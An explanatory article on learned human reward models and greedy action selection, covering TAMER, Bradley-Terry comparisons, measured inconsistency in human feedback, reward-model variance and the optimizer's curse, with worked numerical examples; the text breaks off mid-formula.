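# Noisy human reward signals and the fragility of greedy action selection

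## What is a learned human reward model, and what is greedy action selection?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to behave from numbers that measure how well it is doing. In most textbook problems, a programmer writes the rule that produces these numbers, for example a point for each line cleared in Tetris. Such a rule is hard to write for many tasks, such as giving a polite answer or keeping a robot at a comfortable distance from a person, though most people can judge the results when they see them. Researchers therefore let people supply the judgements. Because people are slow and their time is expensive, researchers also fit a statistical model, called a learned human reward model, to predict how a person would score an action or an answer. The agent uses these predictions in place of the person's scores. In the simplest designs,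 it always takes the option with the highest predicted score, which is called greedy action selection.

The reward model's predictions are never exactly right, because people's feedback varies and some of that variation carries over into the fitted model. An agent that always chooses the option with the highest score may therefore choose one whose score is too high by mistake. The harm depends on the size and kind of the errors, how many options the agent compares, and how it uses the scores.

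### States, actions and values

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor, two steps from a button it must press. The robot is always in one of three states: far from the button, near it, or at it. In each state it can take a few actions, such as stepping forward, waiting or, once it reaches the button, pressing it. After each action the environment returns a reward, which is a single number. Pressing the button gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, and every other action gives 0. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the robot uses to choose an action in each state.

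The robot's return is the sum of its rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight to the button and presses it earns a return of 10 from the state "at", 9 from "near" and 8.1 from "far".

Three further quantities recur throughout the field, and Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, set out the standard definitions. The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

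A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q measures how good an action is under a given plan for what follows, while the advantage measures how much better the action is than what the agent already does. Suppose a robot near the button tosses a coin between stepping forward and waiting, and always presses once it arrives. Stepping forward has Q = 9 and waiting has Q of about 7.4. V is their average, about 8.2, so the advantage of stepping forward is about +0.8. If the robot improves until it steps forward every time, stepping forward still has Q = 9, but V also rises to 9 and the advantage drops to zero.

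### The TAMER method

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, introduced a method for training an agent from a person's live feedback; the name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, then gave it the general form that later work builds on. The method discards the environment's reward altogether. A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The designers suppose that these scores come from some function H(s, a) in the trainer's head, and the agent builds an estimate of it, written Ĥ(s, a). The agent then repeats a short loop:

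1. It reads the current state, computes Ĥ for every available action, and takes the action with the highest value: a = argmax Ĥ(s, a).
2. The person watches and may respond with a score h, such as +1 or −1. If no score arrives, the agent leaves the model alone, since the trainer may have looked away or may have finished.
3. The program works out which action the score was about. People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, so when the agent acts several times a second the program divides the score among recent actions, according to how probable it is that each one prompted it.
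4. The program computes the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), and adjusts the model's parameters a little in the direction that reduces it.

The last step is ordinary regression, which fits a function to examples with numerical labels. Knox and Stone used a linear model, a weighted sum of features of the state and action. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced this with a deep neural network so that the agent could learn from the screen images of a video game. They fitted the network by minimising w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]², where the weight w is larger for actions that the score probably referred to. They kept the same action selection rule.

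When the robot in the corridor is near the button, the model might predict 0.3 for waiting and 0.2 for stepping forward, so the robot waits. The trainer disapproves and sends −1. The error is −1.3, and if each update corrects a tenth of the error, the prediction for waiting falls to 0.17. That is below 0.2, so the robot steps forward the next time it is in this state. If the trainer had pressed the other key by mistake and sent +1, the prediction for waiting would have risen to 0.37 and the robot would have kept waiting, so a single keypress can change the robot's behaviour when two predictions are this close.

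### Greedy and myopic

A TAMER agent is both greedy and myopic, two properties that are easy to confuse. It is greedy because it always takes the action with the highest estimate, and myopic because that estimate covers only the immediate human score, not later ones. An agent can have either property without the other. An agent that computes accurate Q values with γ = 0.9 and always takes the action with the largest value is greedy but far-sighted. An agent that usually takes the action with the highest predicted immediate score, but sometimes picks at random, is myopic but not fully greedy.

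Greedy agents ordinarily explore poorly, because they may never try an action that looks bad at first but would have turned out well. Knox and Stone found that this mattered little in their tasks when the trainer was good. The trainer punishes an unwanted action until its estimate falls below that of an alternative, as in the example above, which pushes the agent to try something new. They make an exception for actions that the trainer does not know about or cannot evaluate, where the agent needs another way to explore.

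With the corridor's original reward, a myopic robot would be useless. Near the button, stepping forward and waiting both earn 0 immediately, so the robot has no reason to prefer the step. A human trainer approves of the step because the trainer knows where it leads. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal base the case for myopia on two observations about people. A person who evaluates behaviour already considers its long-term effects, so the score reflects a full judgement of how desirable the behaviour was. The score is also delayed only by the time the person takes to form and send that judgement. If both observations hold, the agent avoids one of the hard problems of reinforcement learning, which is tracing a distant reward back through a long chain of earlier actions.

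Zhang and colleagues express the same reading in terms of values: the trainer has a desired policy in mind, and the feedback corresponds roughly to Q under that policy. An agent that maximises Ĥ is then maximising an estimate of long-term value, although it calculates only for the present step. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, make the equivalence exact. TAMER is reinforcement learning with γ = 0, where the reward function and the action-value function are the same. This leaves a regression problem, for which statisticians have far more mature tools.

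Myopia has a drawback even when this reading of human scores is right. As Knox and Stone point out, the reward model can represent a policy but not the goal behind it, so the trainer has to micromanage. The corridor robot learns that stepping forward here earns approval, but not that someone wants the button pressed, so if a cabinet blocks the corridor, it has no basis for planning a way round. The reading is also disputed. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people's scores behave more like the advantage than like Q, which would mean that the score for the same action changes as the agent improves.

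Greedy selection makes one demand on the model that is weaker than accuracy. Knox and Stone note that the agent behaves exactly as it would under the trainer's real H provided that

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

for every pair of actions. Only the order has to be right. A model whose scores are all half of what they should be loses nothing. The weakness is that the agent pays no attention to margins, and an error of 0.1 is harmless between actions that differ by 2 and reverses the choice between actions that differ by 0.05.

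### Models fitted to comparisons

Besides scores on a scale, the other common form of feedback is a comparison, in which a person sees two options and says which is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, rely heavily on comparisons because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the earlier terms to this setting. The prompt x is the state, the whole answer y is the action, and the policy is the language model itself, which gives each possible answer some probability. Many methods also simplify the problem by treating each prompt as a separate problem with a single decision. Myopia then does no harm, because there are no later steps to ignore.

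To turn comparisons into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden reward r(x, y) and makes the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depend only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

When the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A difference of 1 raises it to about 73 per cent and a difference of 3 to about 95 per cent. The model therefore allows for disagreement, since with a difference of 1, roughly one comparison in four goes to the worse answer. To fit the reward model, a program searches for the function r̂ that makes people's actual comparisons most probable. Zhang and colleagues describe a version of the formula for robots and video games, where people compare clips of behaviour one or two seconds long and a clip's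 reward is the sum of the rewards of its steps.

The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so the data can determine only those differences. As Liu and colleagues note, adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves every probability unchanged. A score of 7 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt, such as a 4. These relative scores are enough for greedy selection, which picks the answer with the highest score.

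The most direct way to use the fitted model is best-of-N. The language model writes N separate answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score:

y* = argmax r̂(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, N

Best-of-N applies TAMER's selection rule to whole answers. The corridor robot compares the same few actions each time it returns to a state, whereas best-of-N compares N answers freshly sampled from the policy, with N chosen by the designer. With N = 1, the reward model has no influence. Developers can also favour high-scoring answers more gradually by training the language model itself to produce them, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

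### What the score contains

For an option a in state s, the estimate that the agent maximises has three parts:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + b(s, a) + ε(s, a)

Here r is the true reward, the value the designer wants maximised. For a myopic agent, this must be the full value of the action, including its consequences. If researchers collected new feedback and refit the model many times, the bias b would be the difference between the average estimate and the true reward. The noise ε is the difference between one fit's estimate and that average, and it averages to zero over many fits.

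Suppose the trainers watch the corridor robot through a camera that hides its hand, so they approve of every press, including those that miss the button. This error is bias, because more trainers behind the same camera would make it too. A trainer who occasionally presses the wrong key adds noise, which averages out with more feedback. A model too simple to represent the true pattern of preferences also produces bias, however carefully people label. Bias that is the same for every option is harmless here because it raises all the scores equally and doesn't change the robot's choice.

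Writers use the word "variance" for several things, and the remedies for them differ. One is the scatter in people's labels. MacGlashan and colleagues found standard deviations of 21 to 25 points when different people scored the same step on a scale from −50 to 50. Another is the scatter between fitted models, which is the typical size of ε. Label scatter contributes to it, but the two can differ greatly in size. A model fitted to many labels can vary little even when the individual labels vary a lot. In the standard theory that Liu and colleagues review, four times as much feedback halves the scatter of the fitted parameters. Conversely, two neural networks trained on identical labels can disagree about an option, because training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order. Researchers use this by training several models, called an ensemble, and treating their disagreement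 as a sign of uncertainty.

The remaining sense is reward spread, which is how much the predicted reward differs between the options the policy would produce. Spread is not an error. Sixteen answers to a request for the capital of France will probably get similar scores, while sixteen poems may get very different ones. Spread matters because noise distorts the ordering more when it is large relative to the spread. If predictions for a set of poems range over 3 points and the noise is around 0.2, the ordering mostly reflects real differences. If sixteen near-identical answers range over 0.3 points with the same noise, the ordering may be little more than chance.

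If someone picks an option without looking at the scores, its expected noise is zero. A greedy agent instead picks the option with the largest total of r, b and ε, so the noise helps determine which option wins. The central question is what value of ε to expect in the winning option, and how that value changes with the amount of noise, the reward spread and the number of options.

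## Where does the noise in a human reward model come from?

A human reward model is noisy because people score the same behaviour differently on different occasions, and because fitting a model to their scores adds variation of its own. The most direct way to measure the variation in people's scores is to have one person score the same behaviour twice.

### Scoring the same clip twice

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, ran this test on 90 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers watched three-second clips of a robot trying to press a green button. Each clip showed a single arm movement of about 4 to 5 centimetres in one direction. Half of the workers rated every clip as good or bad, and the other half gave it a number from 0 to 10. They saw 200 clips, and the second hundred repeated the first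 hundred in the same order. Nobody told them about the repetition, and three robotics researchers who tried the task beforehand did not notice it.

The table gives the share of clips on which workers agreed with their own earlier score. The last column gives the agreement calculated for a person clicking at random, with every option equally likely.

| Feedback and rule for a match | Workers' self-agreement | Random clicking |
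|---|---|---|
| Good or bad, same label | 76.3% | 50.0% |
| 0 to 10, same number | 25.2% | 9.1% |
| 0 to 10, within 1 point | 58.2% | 25.6% |
| 0 to 10, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40.5% |

Good/bad labels are far more consistent than numerical scores if only an exact repeat counts. With a tolerance of 2 points the difference disappears, so Yu and colleagues conclude that scalar feedback is about as consistent when small mismatches are allowed. But a wide tolerance also makes chance agreement more likely, since a margin of 2 points either way covers up to five of the eleven possible scores. People also favour part of the scale. Someone who picked at random from 6 to 10 would land within 2 points of their earlier score 76 per cent of the time, which is close to what the workers achieved. Good/bad labels can also match by chance, and a person who marked 80 per cent of clips as good, at random,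 would repeat the same label 68 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues report raw agreement without correcting for chance, so it is unclear from their figures which kind of feedback is noisier. The figures do show that people are inconsistent with both, even on a task as simple as pressing a button.

To get a rough error rate from the 76.3 per cent, suppose that each worker has a settled view of every clip and clicks the wrong button with a fixed probability p. Two labels match when both are right or both are wrong, so

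(1 − p)² + p² = 0.763

and p is about 0.14, or one label in seven. This is a crude model. Workers surely hesitated over some clips more than others, and a worker who made the same mistake both times would count as consistent.

Some of the change was a drift towards more generous or harsher ratings. Yu and colleagues compared each worker's average over the first hundred clips with the average over the second, and counted a shift if it moved by more than 0.5 on the 0 to 10 scale, or by more than 0.05 in the share of "good" labels. By that measure, 74 of the 90 workers shifted; 48 became more generous and 26 became harsher. The change was statistically significant for 27 of the 45 workers who gave numbers and 15 of the 45 who gave labels. These shifts happened during a task that took about half an hour.

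A drift like this would do little harm if the trainer scored each action at a steady rate throughout training. But an agent that learns live chooses different actions as training goes on. If the trainer becomes more generous over that time, the actions the agent happened to try late will look better than they are.

The workers also differed from each other. On average, the scores of a worker who gave numbers differed significantly from those of 37 of the 44 others in the group, and the labels of a worker who chose between good and bad differed significantly from those of about 26 of 44. Pooling feedback from several trainers therefore adds more noise, especially if each trainer sees different behaviour.

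The numerical scores varied more than the labels but were not measurably less informative. Yu and colleagues correlated both kinds of feedback with three quantities that learning programs try to estimate from it (Q values, the ranking of actions, and advantages) and found no significant difference between scores and labels on any of them. With 45 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the two are equally informative, but it encouraged the researchers to build STEADY, a filter that cleans up numerical scores before training.

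### Scores that depend on what the agent did before

Boredom, fatigue or growing familiarity with the robot could all have changed the workers' standards. MacGlashan and colleagues tested a more specific cause, the agent's own recent behaviour. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, perhaps because they stop praising what the agent already does well, or perhaps because they get tired. To separate these explanations, MacGlashan and colleagues had people score the same step, at the same point in training, after seeing different behaviour.

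Participants, also from Mechanical Turk, trained a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green squares. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. After every step, the participant moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, and "do nothing" at zero.

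Each participant trained the dog for three walks. In the first two, the dog behaved as the participant expected. In the third it always took the alright route, whatever it had done before. The program fixed all of this in advance, so the scores had no influence on the dog. These are the scores for the first step of the third walk:

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
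|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 |

People rewarded the step when it improved on what they had just seen and punished it when it did not. The mean differed significantly from zero in all three groups, in the directions shown. This contradicts TAMER's assumption that a trainer's score for an action depends only on the state and the action.

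The result fits the advantage less neatly than MacGlashan and colleagues suggest. For a dog that always takes the alright route, taking it again is neither better nor worse than usual, so the step's advantage is zero. For a good dog, the same step is worse than usual, so its advantage is negative. If feedback followed the advantage, people should have punished the good dog more, but on average they punished the alright dog more. The difference was not significant, so it may be chance, or participants may have lost patience with a dog that had ignored their corrections for two walks. The experiment gives good evidence that feedback depends on the dog's policy, but much weaker evidence about exactly how. MacGlashan and colleagues nevertheless built a learning rule, COACH, on the assumption that scores are advantages.

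A model of the form Ĥ(s, a) has no input that describes the agent's earlier behaviour. Suppose a program collects equal numbers of scores from the three groups and fits a single value to this step by least squares. The best fit is the overall mean, −6.4, which is wrong for all three groups and has the wrong sign for one. The variance of the pooled scores is the average variance within the groups, about 509, plus the variance between the three means, about 141, so the standard deviation rises from 22.6 to 25.5. A researcher who saw only states, actions and scores would attribute all of the variance to unreliable trainers, although more than a fifth of it comes from a consistent reaction to the dog's earlier behaviour.

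The same effect produces bias if the trainer gives nearly all the scores for this step while the dog is still bad. The fitted value is then near +10, although the trainer would score the step at about −11 once the dog has become good. Collecting more of the early scores only makes the estimate of +10 more precise. A program that updates its model after every score, as TAMER does, gradually replaces the old reactions with new ones, but it lags behind the trainer by an amount that depends on how often the agent takes the step.

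### Disagreement about language-model answers

Developers of language models mostly check their labels by having several people judge the same answers. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of machine-written research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of the pairs. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80 per cent on 300 pairs of answers. Agreement looks much lower in other recent papers. All three annotators agreed on only 39.18 per cent of the samples in *SocialArena* (2026), and all five agreed on about a quarter in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026).

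These percentages are not comparable as they stand, because the projects used different numbers of people and labels. *SocialArena* gave its annotators four labels to choose from. Three people choosing at random among four labels will all agree 4 × (1/4)³ = 6.25 per cent of the time, so 39.18 per cent is more than six times the chance level. With two labels, three people will all agree by chance 25 per cent of the time, and the 57.8 per cent for research reports is little more than twice that. Statisticians often correct for chance with a coefficient called kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If experts choose each side about equally often, chance gives 50 per cent, and agreement of 71.4 per cent gives a kappa of

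(0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428

which is the value that *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* reports.

A model trained on these labels can be more than 71.4 per cent accurate, although the same paper treats that figure as a practical upper bound. Two experts can disagree because either one has made an error. A model that always picked the report most experts would favour would add no errors of its own, so it would match an individual expert at least as often as a second expert does. If every label had the same chance of being wrong, 71.4 per cent agreement between experts would imply an error rate of about 17 per cent, and the ideal model would match about 83 per cent of the labels. A reward model can therefore be more reliable than the people who labelled its training data, provided that their errors are independent and it learns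 from enough labels.

Even careful people may disagree about which answer is better because they want different things from it, but this doesn't explain why one person's judgement changes when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then compared the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0 per cent). The other 24 include both complete reversals and milder changes, where the person called the answers about equal the second time.

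Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeats in existing datasets of human ratings. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of conversations with language models, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated nearly identical material twice. In 136 of these, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the model offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of 44 large discrepancies on identical material as what survey researchers call non-attitudes, which are answers people give when asked even though they hold no opinion. In another 14, people seemed to have formed a view on the spot and weighed the considerations differently each time. The researchers selected these cases for their large discrepancies,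 so the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are in general.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency shifts ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of the prompts. If they are right, part of what looks like noise is bias, and collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would not remove it. But high ratings could also produce consistency, since someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. This could explain some of the gap.

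### Noise that differs from sample to sample

Some judgements are much noisier than others. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the user asked for 10 AM and one answer changes the time to 2 PM, so nearly everyone will prefer the one that keeps it at 10 AM. In the second pair, one answer offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and reasonable people will choose differently. The paper describes this variation with two flip rates that depend on the sample x: μ(x) is the probability that an answer that deserves approval is labelled negative, and ν(x) is the probability that an answer that does not deserve approval is labelled positive.

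Their own evidence that real labels behave this way is the argument and the two examples. In their experiments, they treated the labels of three public datasets as correct and artificially flipped some, at rates that varied with a trained reward model's predictions. On one dataset, a model fitted directly to the corrupted labels predicted the clean ones worse than always guessing their average would have. This shows how much damage such noise can do when it is present.

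Measurements of real people support the claim more directly. For the research reports, agreement between people (kappa) was 0.503 on law and regulation and 0.476 on science and technology, but 0.371 on daily life and 0.348 on the arts. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, a language model acting as judge also did much better on the material where people agreed with each other, which would be surprising if human disagreement came from random lapses of attention. The three-day retest is consistent with this. People preferred the same answer again in 73.9 per cent of cases when they had first called it "much better", and in 58.6 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". Those figures rest on 46 and 29 comparisons, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The researchers still considered the weaker preferences too unreliable to test their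 models on.

The Bradley-Terry model allows for part of this variation. If a proportion p of people prefer the first answer, the variance of a single label (1 for the first answer, 0 for the second) is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when opinion is evenly split and about 0.05 when 95 per cent of people agree. The labels are therefore noisiest when two answers are close in quality, which is also when a small error can reverse their order. The model does not distinguish a pair that everyone finds about equal from a pair that divides people into two strongly opposed camps. Both produce a split near 50 per cent, so the model assigns both a reward difference near zero.

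Uneven noise can put a reward model's ranking in the wrong order even with unlimited data. Under Pan and colleagues' definitions, the share of positive labels that an answer receives is

observed rate = (1 − μ − ν) × true rate + ν

where the true rate is the share of positive labels it would receive if nobody made an error. Suppose answer A has a true rate of 0.8 and answer B one of 0.7. If people flip 30 per cent of the labels on both, in either direction, the observed rates are 0.62 and 0.58. The scores move closer together but A still comes first. Now suppose that B is easy to judge and people flip only 5 per cent of its labels. Its observed rate becomes 0.68, and B overtakes A. A model that fits these labels perfectly will prefer the worse answer because people find it easier to judge. The errors in individual labels are random, but their effect on the score is a bias. Pan and colleagues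 propose a correction that estimates the flip rates from a small set of carefully checked labels.

### Why rarely tried actions have the least certain scores

A reward model combines many labels, which removes much of the random error in each. To see how much, suppose that n people score the same action independently, and that each score is the true value plus an error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The model's estimate is the average score, and its error is the average of the n individual errors:

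(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

The variances of independent errors add, so the sum has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The standard deviation of the estimate's error is the square root of that, σ/√n.

With σ = 22 points, roughly the scatter in the virtual-dog study, a single score has a typical error of 22 points. Averaging 4 scores reduces the error to 11, 25 scores to 4.4, and 100 scores to 2.2. The first few scores for an action reduce the error quickly, but each further reduction takes more scores.

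Since n is counted separately for each action, the actions with the fewest scores have the least certain estimates. Suppose that trainers have scored one action 100 times and another only 4 times, and that the second is truly worse by 5 points. The error in the estimated difference has a standard deviation of √(2.2² + 11²), or about 11.2 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the worse action appears better about one time in three. With 100 scores for each action, this would happen about one time in twenty. An agent that gathers its own feedback tends to produce this kind of imbalance because it keeps taking the action it currently rates highest, so only that action collects new scores.

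The formula depends on the errors being independent, and scores from one trainer often are not. If any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average becomes

σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ]

and more labels cannot bring it below ρσ². With σ = 22 and a correlation of 0.2, a hundred scores leave a typical error of 10 points, where independent scores would leave 2.2. A trainer who misunderstands one particular action will produce correlated errors of this kind. A trainer who is generous about everything will do less damage, because raising all the scores equally leaves their order alone, unless a stricter trainer scored the competing actions. Whether the shared error counts as noise or as bias depends on where new feedback would come from: another trainer might not repeat the mistake, but the same one probably would.

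Reward models rarely keep a separate average for each action. They learn from features, and a label for one option also changes the predictions for similar options. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the variance of the prediction for an option with features φ is

σ² × φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ

where Φ is a table with one row of features for each label in the training data. If every action has its own feature, the expression reduces to σ²/n. Otherwise it measures how well the training data cover options like this one, and it is large for options unlike anything that people have scored. Language models make this the normal case. A person compares two particular answers once, the model will probably never produce either of them again, and the score of a new answer rests entirely on its resemblance to old ones.

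### Identical training, different scores

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) measured how much random choices in training, such as a network's starting weights, change a reward model's scores when the labels stay the same. They trained ten reward models in the same way on the same dataset of about 50,000 comparisons, then used each to score a correct, unremarkable answer to "Who created Superman?" The scores varied widely.

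They repeated the exercise with the preferred answers from four sets of test questions, covering easy chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and computed the variance of the ten scores for each answer. Their text gives variances between 3 and 14, with an average above 4 in each set. The caption to their chart differs slightly, giving medians above 3.81 and values as high as 10. Either way, the typical standard deviation is about 2 points. This is a large spread, since under the Bradley-Terry formula a 2-point difference between two answers means 88 per cent of people would prefer the higher-scoring one.

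Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so it would be harmless if each model added its own constant to every score. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also computed the difference between each model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers to the same question. These differences also varied substantially between models, so a constant shift cannot explain the disagreement.

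The ten models were less separate than the description suggests. Banerjee and colleagues first trained one complete model, built on Gemma-2B-IT, a small open language model from Google. They then froze all of it except the last layer, which turns 2,048 internal features into a score, and trained ten such layers side by side. The ten models therefore share any mistake in the features, and their disagreement understates the true uncertainty to that extent. The disagreement may also overstate the uncertainty, because some of it could be left over from the layers' starting weights. These weights are the only obvious source of difference, since the ten layers received the same comparisons in the same order. The layers were trained together for only half a pass through the data, and longer training might have reduced the disagreement.

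Banerjee and colleagues give three reasons why reward models vary: developers train them on far less data than the language models they are built from, the training procedure is random, and people who give absolute scores disagree. They model all three as a normally distributed error added to the true reward, with a variance σ²(x, y) that depends on the prompt and the answer. The variance differs because some scores are much less certain than others, and they use this to design a variance-aware way of training language models. They also assume that the errors for different answers are independent. This simplifies proofs but is unlikely to hold exactly, since a model that overrates one long-winded answer will probably overrate others.

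A reward model's average performance can be stable even when its individual judgements vary. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a reward model with five different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and tested the results on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. The overall score varied by only about 0.011 between seeds, but the score on Ties, a section that depends on fine distinctions between answers, varied by 0.072. When all five runs used the same seed, the variation on Ties fell to 0.008, so nearly all of it came from the random choices in training rather than the hardware. Two reward models with almost the same overall score may therefore choose different winners among answers of similar quality.

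## Why does choosing the highest estimate pick out errors?

An estimate can be right on average and still be too high on average when a greedy agent acts on it. The agent acts on an estimate only when it is the highest one available, and a positive error makes that more likely. This effect is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that it affects anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The paper's examples are research projects and oil fields, but the same mathematics applies to a robot's actions or a language model's answers.

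### The size of the overestimate

Suppose two answers have the same true reward r, and a reward model scores them r + ε₁ and r + ε₂. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them:

max(ε₁, ε₂) = (ε₁ + ε₂)/2 + |ε₁ − ε₂|/2

The first term averages zero. In the second, the difference ε₁ − ε₂ has standard deviation σ√2, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is about 0.80 times its standard deviation. The second term therefore averages half of 0.80 × 1.41σ, or about 0.56σ. The winning score is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average, although neither score is biased.

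With K options, the highest error is below some value v only if all K errors are below it. If each has probability F(v) of being below v, the probability for all of them is F(v)^K. A single normal error is below one standard deviation 84 per cent of the time. For ten errors the figure is 0.84¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, so the winner of ten equally good options is usually overrated by more than σ. The average overestimate is

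E[overestimate] = κ(K) × σ

where κ(K) is the average of the highest of K standard normal draws:

| Options (K) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ(K) | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

The overestimate grows ever more slowly. Going from 10 options to 100 adds only about one more standard deviation.

The curse doesn't depend on normal errors or on equally good options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The chosen option has at least as high an estimate as the truly best one, and its true value is no higher. It follows that

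r̂(chosen) − r(chosen) ≥ r̂(best) − r(best)

The noise doesn't affect which option is truly best, so if the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the overestimate of the chosen option, must therefore average zero or more.

The overestimate is smaller when the options' errors are positively correlated. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose scores are each equally likely to be 1 point too high or 1 point too low. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the winning score is 0.5 points too high on average. If both scores are always wrong in the same direction, the winning score is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overestimate is zero. For normally distributed errors, a correlation of ρ multiplies the overestimate found with independent errors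 by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

Real differences between the options reduce it too. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and a standard deviation of 1 in each estimate:

| Gap between neighbouring options (Δ) | Chance of choosing the best | Average overestimate of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
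| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The overestimates in the last column come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after a reader found an error in their simulation. The original paper gave much smaller figures, such as 0.22 for a gap of 1, and these still appear in teaching material.

### An inflated estimate is not yet a worse choice

A greedy agent can badly overestimate the option it chooses and still have chosen the best one. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the two problems. They study companies that test several versions of something, such as a web page, and adopt the one with the best results. The top estimate can exceed the true value of the chosen option, and it can exceed the true value of the best option. The difference between these two excesses is the regret, which is the value lost by choosing something other than the best:

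[r̂(chosen) − r(chosen)] − [r̂(chosen) − r(best)] = r(best) − r(chosen)

In the three-option example with a gap of 1, the chosen option is overestimated by 0.54, while the top estimate exceeds the best option's true value by about 0.22. The difference, 0.32, is the average regret. Smith and Winkler's original paper also gives 0.22, which suggests that their first simulation compared the top estimate with the best option's true value when it should have used the chosen option's.

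For two options, the regret has a simple formula. If their true values differ by D, the difference between their estimates is normal with mean D and standard deviation σ√2. The agent chooses the worse option when this difference comes out negative, so

P(worse option) = Φ(−D / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When the gap equals the noise, D = σ, this is Φ(−0.71), or about 24 per cent. Banerjee and colleagues' ten reward models typically disagreed about an answer by around 2 points. If such errors were independent between answers, a greedy agent comparing two answers whose true rewards differ by 1 point would choose the worse one 36 per cent of the time.

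The average regret is D times this probability. It is small when the options are nearly equal, because a mistake loses little reward, and when they are far apart, because mistakes are rare. With σ = 1, it is about 0.05 for gaps of 0.1 and 3, and it peaks at about 0.24 when the gap is roughly as large as the noise. The overestimate, by contrast, is largest when the options are equal and the regret is zero.

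Some of this regret is unavoidable. Suppose that before seeing any scores, the designer has the same expectation for every option: its true reward is normally distributed with mean m and variance τ². Statisticians call this a prior. If an option's estimate has noise variance σ², Bayes' rule gives its expected true reward as

m + w × (r̂ − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

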